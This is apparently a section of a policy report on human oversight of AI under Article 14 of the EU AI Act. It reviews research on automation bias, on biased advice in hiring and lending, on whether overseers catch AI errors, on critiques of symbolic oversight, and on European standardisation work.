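The study closest to the assumption in Article 14 is a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025). It recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course covering what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

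Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and doctors given faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the single most likely diagnosis, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points. Using the chatbot was optional, and NEJM Clinician's summary for doctors, *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted it. Half of the faulty-advice group's cases contained no planted error, so the loss on the faulty cases was probably larger than the average.

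The trial shows that doctors remain vulnerable to automation bias even after a course far longer than any likely warning. The course may still have helped. Every participant had taken it, so the trial could not show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. The trial also compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so some of the gap in performance may come from doctors who ignored the faulty recommendation but would have benefited from a correct one.

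Training may also help doctors gain more from language models, as suggested by recent work cited in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation study. That is compatible with Qazi and colleagues' result, since a course can teach people to use good advice well without teaching them to spot bad advice. Research on such teaching is at an early stage. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a pilot lecture and chatbot exercise for second-year medical students, says that evaluation of automation bias at that level of training is limited.

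*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assistance with the notes of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot wholesale. But the comparison did not include deliberately planted errors, so it could not show what the doctors would have done with a wrong recommendation. If the chatbot and the doctors mostly agreed, the two sets of notes would look alike whether or not the doctors checked the chatbot's recommendations.

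### Changing the screen and the workload

A provider can also change the point at which the overseer sees the AI's advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes a study in which people deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own judgement. The effect was clearer in experienced clinicians than the researchers had expected, and it was particularly strong when doctors saw a language model's explanation first.

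In the hiring example, the software company could hide each score until the recruiter has read the application and entered a provisional view. This does not depend on her remembering anything about automation bias. But it takes time, and a supermarket that buys a ranking program to avoid reading 400 applications a day will not want to read them all. The company could instead hide scores only for a random sample of applications, or only for applicants the program is about to reject. The method also does not help where a system monitors for rare events and the overseer has nothing to judge until it raises an alarm.

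Explanations are a more popular remedy, but the evidence for them is weaker. *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope, covers an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians worked with deliberately biased AI predictions. Their accuracy fell to 61.7% with the predictions alone and to 63.9% with an explanation added, and the difference was not statistically significant. Together with the Columbia finding, this suggests that a provider should test an explanation on users before presenting it as a safeguard, since a fluent justification may make a wrong answer more convincing.

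Workload is mostly up to the deployer. An editorial on Jabbour and colleagues' experiment predicted that the time pressure many clinicians work under would make these errors worse. Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about competing tasks is consistent with this. Laux and Ruschemeier note that spreading work more evenly can reduce automation bias without making anyone more aware of it, and they criticise the Act for limiting the provider's duty to awareness. They also mention testing people's susceptibility to bias before choosing them for a role, which only the deployer can do.

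Even an overseer who has enough time may lose motivation. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked computer scientists and psychologists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades, or on the kinds of answer where they understood the system to be weak. The study was not designed to measure whether these strategies catch more errors, but the strategies suggest that a warning is more useful when it names a system's specific weaknesses. For example, telling a recruiter that a program often misreads foreign diplomas shows them where to look for errors, which a general warning about over-reliance does not.

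### When awareness turns into distrust

A warning can also make people too quick to override correct outputs. Suppose the hiring program misplaces 50 of 1,000 applicants. Before the warning, the recruiter corrects 10 of these mistakes and wrongly overrides 10 correct placements, which leaves 50 wrong decisions. After it, she corrects 25 mistakes but wrongly overrides 60 correct placements, which leaves 85. A provider that counted only the mistakes she corrected would report an improvement, even though the total number of wrong decisions rose.

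People often distrust algorithms even without warnings. According to Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, about 75% of studies on algorithm aversion found that people distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. The effect was strongest among highly trained experts, such as physicians. These findings are compatible with automation bias, since the same person can accept one wrong recommendation and reject a correct one an hour later. Laux and Ruschemeier leave open whether the two tendencies cancel each other out. Even if they balance in the average rate of agreement with the system, each still leads to wrong decisions.

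Dratsch and colleagues' results show that people can resist bad advice without distrusting advice in general. The very experienced radiologists did much better than the inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, and slightly better when it was right. If they had simply ignored the AI product, they should have lost some of the benefit of its correct suggestions. Skitka's briefing experiment doesn't show whether the same was true of the students, because its outcome measures were omission and commission errors. Commission errors may have fallen partly because some students began to ignore correct directives as well as wrong ones.

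### What a provider can expect from a warning alone

Suppose the software company relies on a page in its manual and a reminder above the ranking. The reminder closely resembles Skitka's "Verify" prompt, which had no measurable effect. The page might help if the supermarket turned it into a proper briefing. At the rates in Skitka's experiment, the briefing would reduce the number of wrong recommendations recruiters accept from 64 out of 100 to about 43. Those rates come from students in a flight simulator, so the company would need its own test before relying on them for recruiters.

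The company should expect no improvement where the program fails without a visible sign. If it drops ten years of experience from a scanned application, a recruiter who has read about automation bias still sees a tidy profile with a plausible score. To help her, the company would have to change the product, for instance by showing the original document beside the extracted data and marking passages the program could not read. It could also supply practice cases that include bad rankings and missing information. These measures cost more than a paragraph in the manual, but the company would need to develop them only once for all its customers.

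## Do human overseers catch the errors of AI systems?

Overseers catch some errors and add others. Article 14(2) requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks, so the relevant comparison is between a system with an overseer and the same system without one. In experiments, adding a person usually improves the results if the person is more accurate than the system, and usually worsens them if the system is more accurate. In an experiment by European Commission researchers, recruiters and bankers were no more likely to reject discriminatory advice than fair advice.

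### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, tested whether professionals would correct a biased AI system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play job and loan applicants. As a stand-in for work, the applicants did as many sums as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.

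The researchers then trained programs to predict from personal details who would do many sums or repay a lot. The "generic" programs used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. They favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" programs left out gender and nationality.

Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 decided without a program, 474 saw a fair program's grades for each applicant, and 477 saw a generic program's grades. The researchers told the last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how many sums a chosen applicant had done or how much the applicant had repaid.

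Even when a program graded one applicant two full grades above the other, participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They followed the generic programs as often as the fair ones, so the warning about discrimination did not make them noticeably more sceptical. The full report on the experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), shows that participants also rated the generic programs no less fair than the fair ones.

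The Centre's public summaries of this result are both accurate, though they sound contradictory. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) says overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) says they were just as likely to follow advice from an AI system whether or not it was programmed for fairness. Participants rejected much of the advice, but they did not reject discriminatory advice more often, as they would have needed to do to catch the errors.

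The advice still influenced whom participants chose. Those without a program tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair programs, the preference for women disappeared. The generic programs pushed choices towards men and Germans and led to discrimination against Italians. The 2024 paper reports that participants using the generic programs discriminated against women overall, but the detailed analysis of the same experiment in the 2025 report finds that only male participants did so.

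Participants' own preferences also affected their choices. Before showing them any applicants, the researchers had asked which kinds of applicant they favoured, and 60% preferred Germans. Participants who said they preferred women or Italians chose more of them, and this link was about equally strong whether they had a fair program, a generic program or no program. Human review therefore added the reviewers' biases without cancelling the program's.

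Overriding the programs did not produce better choices either. The table shows the average performance of the applicants participants chose and of those the programs recommended.

| Task and program | Applicants chosen by participants | Applicants recommended by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, no program | 59.1 sums | – |
| Hiring, fair | 59.9 sums | 61.2 sums |
| Hiring, generic | 59.9 sums | 64.8 sums |
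| Lending, no program | 109.1 points repaid | – |
| Lending, fair | 107.2 points repaid | 114.9 points repaid |
| Lending, generic | 109.8 points repaid | 119.8 points repaid |

Participants without a program did no better than chance, and access to a program did not improve participants' choices. But the table probably makes the programs look better than they are, because the researchers trained and tested them on the same applicants. The fair hiring program's picks were also barely better than the average applicant, who did 61 sums, so recruiters lost little by ignoring it.

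The payment scheme also matters, because the generic programs picked better performers than the fair ones, so participants who resisted discriminatory advice could expect to earn less. A recruiter whose employer rewards her for productive hires faces a similar conflict. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said their role was to represent their employer, and they did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that when policies require fairness tests of AI systems, the tests should also cover the decisions people make with those systems.

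### What many experiments show together

Poor results like those of the professionals in this experiment are common in research on AI advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as the recruiter does in the hiring example.

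Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, allows results on different scales to be compared. Across 370 comparisons, combinations of people and AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. The second figure matters most for Article 14(2), because "the AI alone" is the system without an overseer.

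The type of task also mattered. The combinations fell short in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), which resemble most high-risk uses, such as deciding whom to interview. In tasks where people created content such as text or images, the estimate was positive but not statistically distinguishable from zero. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages cannot predict how a particular recruiter will do with a particular program.

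Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI. They used AI agents to find studies and extract the data, and by October 2026 had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI again did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). Excluding experiments with unusual results reduced this shortfall to 0.20.

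The newer analysis is less directly about oversight because it covers writing and other creative work as well as decisions, but it shows that the problem did not disappear when AI improved. Unlike in the 2024 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that finding as exploratory, since experiments that offered explanations may have differed in other ways.

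### How overrides can add errors

An override replaces the system's answer with the overseer's, so overrides reduce errors only if the overseer is right more often than the system in the cases she overrides.

When an overseer reviews a system's yes-or-no decisions, she lowers the error rate only if she corrects more errors than she adds. If a share *e* of the system's outputs is wrong, and she corrects a share *c* of the wrong outputs and overrides a share *w* of the correct ones, the error rate changes from *e* to *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*. The new rate is lower only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*.

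Suppose a hiring program wrongly accepts or rejects 50 of 1,000 applicants for interview. A recruiter who corrects 60% of these errors and wrongly overrides 2% of the correct decisions fixes 30 cases and spoils 19, so her oversight helps. If the software company improves the program so that it makes 10 errors in 1,000, a recruiter with the same rates fixes six cases and spoils about 20, so her oversight now does more harm than good. To break even with the improved program, she would have to wrongly override no more than about 0.6% of correct decisions.

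An experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss produced both outcomes. It used the same design, participant pool and level of AI accuracy for different tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Bird pictures | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

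With the hotel reviews, people added four more errors per 100 cases than they removed. With the birds, the error rate fell from 27% to 10%, so people corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. This hypothesis is plausible because judging whether an answer is wrong often takes the same knowledge as finding the right one.

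Risk depends on how serious errors are as well as how many there are. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, judge effectiveness by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. If a recruiter wrongly invites 20 weak applicants, each mistake may take up half an hour of the supermarket's time. If she also stops the program from rejecting everyone with a foreign name, her oversight may be worthwhile even though the total number of errors has risen, because wrongly rejecting a good applicant does more harm than inviting a weak one.

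### When the system is far more accurate than its overseer

AI systems now outperform many of the professionals who might oversee them. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

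*Better than a doctor* (Park, 2026), a Korean news report on the study, puts the number of very hard cases at 304. The system therefore got about 52 of them wrong, which left many errors for an overseer to correct. But if the physicians had replaced the system's diagnosis in 100 of these cases chosen at random, the number of correct diagnoses would have fallen from about 83 to about 36. Even if they had known which 52 diagnoses were wrong, at the same accuracy they would have found the right answer in only about 19 of those cases. The true number would probably be lower, because cases the system gets wrong are likely to be harder for physicians too.

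The study compared the system with physicians who worked separately, so it does not show how well they would have overseen it. They might have recognised mistakes in its diagnoses that they could not have avoided on their own. Park also relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams, not generalists, normally handle such difficult cases in hospitals. A specialist would narrow the gap, but overriding the system would still help only when she is more likely than the system to be right. Microsoft has begun a clinical study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that involves real patients.

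Article 14 makes no exception for systems that outperform all their available overseers. Its override requirement still applies as far as is appropriate and proportionate, so the provider of a very accurate system cannot remove the override button just because people use it badly. The provider can, however, help overseers recognise when an override is likely to be right.

### Errors that people recognise easily

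An overseer can be much less accurate than a system overall and still improve its results if some of its errors are obvious to her. Suppose a hospital's computer attaches one patient's blood tests to another patient's file, and the system confidently diagnoses a disease from them. A nurse who could not make the diagnosis herself may notice that the tests came from a man of 80, while her patient is 30. If she intervenes only when she sees such a mismatch, she will correct some errors and add very few.

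Gaube and colleagues say that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. They distinguish this from two other ways oversight can succeed. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In synergy, the person relies on the system when it is right and intervenes when it is wrong, well enough that the two together outperform either alone.

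The meta-analyses tested for synergy, which is a higher standard than Article 14 sets. An overseer who only catches mixed-up files could reduce risk, as the article intends, without being a better diagnostician than the system. But if she also overrides diagnoses that merely seem odd to her, those overrides may cancel the benefit.

A provider can use this distinction when it designs a system. If the hiring program displays the original application beside the extracted data, the recruiter can spot experience missing from the data without predicting job performance better than the program does. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment asked for better guidance on when to override, and a list of recognisable failures would give them some.

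Another approach is to divide the task in advance and give people only the parts they do better. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis tried this, too few to show a clear benefit. In the 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with better results from people and AI combined, but this evidence is also exploratory. A recruiter who handles only one part of a task may not see the errors in the rest.

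People and AI can also compensate for each other's errors without one overseeing the other. In simulations with more than 2,100 written medical cases, groups combining medical professionals and AI models gave the most accurate diagnoses, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. Combining diagnoses can help only if people and AI tend to fail on different cases, so the result suggests that human judgement still contains information that AI lacks. But the researchers combined diagnoses that had already been made. In practice, an overseer who sees the AI's answer first may adopt it and so lose much of her independent information.

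### From experiments to real work

Workplace evidence on how people use AI advice is mixed. Gaudeul and colleagues summarise two field experiments on technology-sector recruitment by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, in which AI helped close the gender gap in hiring. It corrected evaluators' beliefs, and women were more willing to apply because applicants saw AI as fairer. Because the AI reduced a human bias, evaluators who ignored its advice would have made the outcome worse. However, the experiments concern AI's effect on discrimination and do not show whether evaluators would have caught its errors.

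In a study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, police officers followed AI advice when it matched their intuitive professional judgement. An officer who works this way catches the system's errors when her intuition is right, but she also rejects correct advice that contradicts her intuition and accepts wrong advice when she would have made the same mistake.

HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, examined how people and automated processes work together on lending decisions. It argues that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. For example, a loan officer may know that an applicant's income fell because of parental leave and will soon recover. But ambiguous cases are also the ones where it is hardest to tell whether an override was right. If the officer rejects someone the system would have approved, the bank never learns whether that person would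 have repaid. Employers have the same problem with applicants they turn away, so ordinary business records can reveal only some of the mistaken overrides.

Trained staff may do better in real work than in experiments because they often know things the system does not. A real recruiter can telephone an applicant or ask the store manager what the job involves. The Joint Research Centre deliberately gave its programs and its participants the same information, which made the comparison fair but removed one of the best reasons to have an overseer. Participants also had to use a stranger's age and income to predict how many sums she could do, a skill recruiters do not practise. They had doubts about which characteristics they saw and how the program presented its advice, and they complained that they received no feedback.

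The type of participant may also matter. The 2026 meta-analysis found that crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks, tended to benefit less from AI than other participants, but the 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participant. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that the tasks and arrangements researchers study may not be typical of how organisations use AI.

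Other conditions of real work probably make oversight worse. Participants in the hiring and lending experiment made 12 decisions. A recruiter may make hundreds a week for months, using a program that is usually right and working for a manager who wants the vacancies filled. A half-hour experiment cannot show how the recruiter's attention changes over those months. To find out whether oversight reduces the risks of its own system, a provider would need to test that oversight with people who do the job, under their usual time limits and with their usual information, and compare the results with those of the system alone.

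## Why do critics say that unmeasured oversight gives only symbolic assurance?

Critics of human oversight rules object that governments and companies take credit for a safeguard that nobody has tested. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People credit human oversight with reducing the risks of AI systems, and accept some systems partly for that reason.
2. Overseers often cannot do what the rules ask of them.
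3. Nobody has to show that the overseers of a particular system can do it.
4. Therefore, oversight rules make risky systems look acceptable and supply someone to blame, without adding protection.

If overseers often fail and nobody checks them, having an untested overseer is no reason to believe a system is safe. The critics' broader conclusion does not follow, because some overseers may still be doing the job well, and the claim about blame needs its own evidence.

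The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, takes roughly this narrower view in its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight of automated decisions. It warns that mistaken assumptions about overseers create a false sense of security. It also calls for standard ways to measure how well overseers perform, because without them oversight "risks becoming a mere procedural formality". The paper says it offers no legal interpretation, so it takes no position on what Article 14 requires.

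There is good evidence that people credit oversight with reducing risk. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes keeping a human involved as the default answer in current US policy on government AI. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, explains that oversight under Article 14 should also build trust and so encourage organisations to adopt AI. That trust is misplaced if the overseers cannot do their job. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the AI Act, argues that the Act's version of oversight rests on problematic assumptions about human judgement, but still calls oversight a necessary safeguard.

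### Green's survey and proposal

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, developed the argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies, including the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, and found three approaches to oversight. The table's last column illustrates how a benefits agency might claim to follow each one without gaining any protection.

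| Approach | Policies | How an agency might claim to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | An official clicks "confirm" on every decision |
| Stress that officials keep their discretion | 14 | Officials may overrule the algorithm but almost never do |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Officials receive training, but nobody checks whether they catch errors |

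Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. Second, as a result, the policies legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing their problems. Agencies adopt the algorithms with a false sense of security, and both they and their suppliers can avoid accountability because an official supposedly had the final say.

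The EDPS describes a Polish case that fits this pattern. Between 2014 and 2019, the public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had the power to override the category. But they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

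Green proposes to make institutions, rather than individual overseers, the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and support any planned human oversight with empirical evidence. If none existed, it would have to run experiments with people using the algorithm. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if its case then passed a democratic process of public review. Under this proposal, the Polish employment services would have had to explain why a score should determine a job seeker's support, and then show that advisers with normal caseloads could correct wrong scores.

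Green would not be satisfied by evidence that oversight works, because even effective oversight could legitimise an unjust system. If a government decided to deny help to anyone with poor job prospects, for example, advisers who corrected every wrong score would carry out an unjust policy more accurately. The EDPS similarly argues that some systems, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, should be rejected rather than placed under human supervision.

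Institutional review can be symbolic too. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm. Green's public review would avoid this weakness only if the reviewers could reject an algorithm.

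His proposal also suits governments better than private companies. Voters have a claim to decide how a state employment service treats job seekers, but they do not usually approve the software that a supermarket buys. The demand for evidence applies more easily to private companies, since a rejected applicant loses just as much when the employer is private.

Defenders of Article 14 can dispute two of the critics' premises. The first is that oversight always fails. Overseers do improve results when they are more accurate than the system or can recognise its mistakes, but a provider needs a test to know whether its own overseers do so. The second is that nobody has to show that oversight works. This will no longer be true if courts read Article 9 as requiring providers to test oversight with people, but no court has yet adopted that reading.

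Even a good test result may not last. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people stay competent through practice, and that AI now does much of the work that provided it. A recruiter who judged applications well when the supermarket bought its ranking program may be much worse at it after three years of reading mostly scores.

### Institutions that expect overseers to fail

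In 2023, Johann Laux, who later wrote the legal analysis of automation bias with Ruschemeier, took up Green's demand for evidence. He drew on the idea from democratic theory that people have good reason to trust a government when its institutions are built on distrust. Elections and courts, for example, exist partly because officials may be incompetent or self-interested. Laux argues that rules on AI should assume the same of human overseers.

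The EDPS summarises his six principles. Organisations should justify their use of a system in detailed reports. Auditors and review panels should serve limited terms, so that they don't become too close to the companies they check. Several people should share important decisions, and each oversight body should have narrow powers. People harmed by poor oversight should be able to go to court. Organisations should publish how their oversight works and any test results.

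These principles can conflict. An auditor who must leave after a few years is harder to capture but has less time to learn the job. Groups can also amplify their members' mistakes instead of correcting them. Laux does not claim that his principles would remove all risk, and he directs them mainly at public institutions. He also warns that evidence is easier to gather on deaths and injuries than on fairness, where people disagree about the right answer.

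In 2023, Laux thought it would go too far to read the Commission's proposal for the AI Act as requiring empirical tests of oversight. He wanted the European standards to fill the gap by requiring companies to disclose how well their overseers perform. Laux and Ruschemeier later read the final Act more strictly.

Tests of ability would miss bad incentives, one of the problems Laux has in mind. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, an automated system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices. The EDPS reports that staff could in theory override the notices, but management's targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. The same employees might have caught most of the errors in a test.

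### Who takes the blame

The claim that oversight shifts blame comes largely from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can absorb the moral and legal responsibility, even if that person had little control over the system, so the technology appears faultless.

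One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The angle of the wings to the oncoming air became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the alarm returned. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' failure to understand the situation. They gave less prominence to the fact that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

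Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, and no certificate covers how the pilot and the autopilot work together. If the autopilot hands over as designed and the plane crashes, the crash can only count as the pilot's failure. A conformity assessment under the AI Act could have the same effect if it checked only that the hiring program had a warning and an override button. The program would be officially compliant, and every wrong rejection would look like the recruiter's mistake.

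Operators may also be partly at fault. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. But the car's software failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and the built-in Volvo safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time, were switched off while Uber's software was driving. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece written while the Act was still a proposal, adds that the car alerted the driver only 0.2 seconds before the collision, which was too late for even an attentive driver to respond.

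Elish studied a few famous accidents and mostly American press coverage, so her work shows how blame can shift but not how often it does. In her counterexample, the press blamed the computer when the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The operators could not see the malfunction, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard of the accidents.

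The AI Act partly answers the concern about blame, because its duties and fines fall on providers and deployers, not on the recruiter personally. However, it does not stop the supermarket from disciplining her or the software company from pointing out that she approved every rejection. *Humans Outside the Loop*, an article on US liability law, proposes the more direct remedy of shifting liability from the people overseeing AI to people outside the decision process. The EDPS recommends that organisations investigate the causes of each failure, including the design of alerts and procedures, before blaming the overseer.

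### What the human is for

Defenders of oversight can also reply that it has purposes other than catching errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list many of them in *Humans in the Loop*, although they too criticise how lawmakers use human oversight. Lawmakers fall into what the paper calls the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", when they simply add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses. The combination has problems of its own, such as a slow reviewer who holds up a fast algorithm and makes its decisions less consistent.

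Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to decide what role the person has, and then to regulate the person, the machine and the organisation together. They use the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an "anti-example". The table applies their nine roles to the hiring example.

| Role | What the recruiter does | Must she spot wrong outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Rescues an applicant the program misjudged | Yes |
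| Resilience | Takes over when the program breaks down | Only obvious breakdowns |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for a rejection | No, but she must know the case |
| Dignitary | Gives the applicant a hearing by a person | No, but she must really consider the application |
| Accountability | Answers for the decision | No, but she needs control over it |
| Stand-in | Represents human values in the process | No |
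| Friction | Slows down hasty decisions | No |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job that the program might have replaced | No |
| Interface | Answers applicants' questions about the program | No |

Human review can also let people contest a decision. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for a person to intervene and challenge the result themselves. A rejected applicant may value this even if the reviewer rarely changes the outcome.

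This reply mostly changes what oversight is for. Under Article 14(2), oversight must still aim to reduce risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A provider that relies on recruiters to reduce wrongful rejections cannot excuse their failure by saying that they treat applicants respectfully. Part of the reply does bear on the argument, because dignity is a fundamental right in EU law and a hearing may protect it, but only if the hearing is real. A recruiter who has not read an application cannot give honest reasons for rejecting it, and an appeal is worth little if the reviewer always agrees with the program.

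### One safeguard among several

Article 14 operates alongside requirements on data, accuracy and risk management, so people may still be protected when oversight is weak. The EDPS describes oversight as one of several complementary measures. This answers the critics' argument to the extent that the other measures make a system safe enough that it matters little whether the overseer catches anything.

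However, the expectation of human review can weaken the other safeguards. The EDPS warns that organisations may neglect testing because they assume that people will catch the defects. Suppose the software company could reduce its program's errors to 30 per 1,000 applicants, but stops at 50 because recruiters will review the results. If the recruiters correct only 10, 40 errors remain, which is 10 more than if the company had made the further reduction and used no recruiters.

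IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, is an example of this kind of reliance. According to the EDPS, its providers assumed that doctors would catch unsafe recommendations, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge them.

### The cost of proof and the effect on design

Requiring proof that oversight works could keep useful systems off the market, or favour large companies that can afford the studies. If a hiring program is less biased than the recruiters who would otherwise decide alone, a year's delay means another year of more biased hiring. This is a serious objection to Green's remedy, but it does not refute his diagnosis. A regulator that considers proof too expensive still has no evidence that the oversight works, and should not accept a riskier system because a human oversees it.

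Some evidence may be fairly easy to collect. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS asks EU institutions whether they track how often their overseers detect errors and override the system. It also asks whether they regularly insert artificial anomalies, where this would harm no one, and record how accurately and quickly overseers respond. The checklist is meant for self-assessment, not as a formal test of compliance, and it recommends more demanding oversight where the risks are higher.

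A duty can improve a system's design even if nobody measures the result, which is the most direct reply to the claim that oversight rules add no protection. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank. They had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they misjudged the level and shut off pumps that were supplying water to the system. A rule requiring the control room to show the water level would have helped even if nobody had measured the operators' error rate. Crootof and colleagues count nuclear reactors, railways and medical devices among the areas where regulating people and machines together has succeeded. Article 14 could similarly improve a hiring program by requiring it to show recruiters the information they need to question a score.

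But some design changes that seem helpful make decisions worse. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, some with a program's recommendations. Their accuracy fell significantly when they received wrong recommendations with easily understood explanations. A provider might add such explanations to help overseers interpret the output, as Article 14(4)(c) requires.

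## What must a European oversight standard contain, and how far has it got?

The Commission has ordered a standard that covers every element of Article 14, but it has not expressly told the standards bodies to make providers test how well overseers perform. The Commission's science service expects such tests. The standards bodies released a draft for public comment in summer 2026, more than a year after the original deadline, and have not yet finished the standard.

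Two private organisations are responsible for the work, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC). Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany. In June 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. According to the European Commission, its experts come from industry, society and academia and apply through their national bodies.

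### What the Commission ordered

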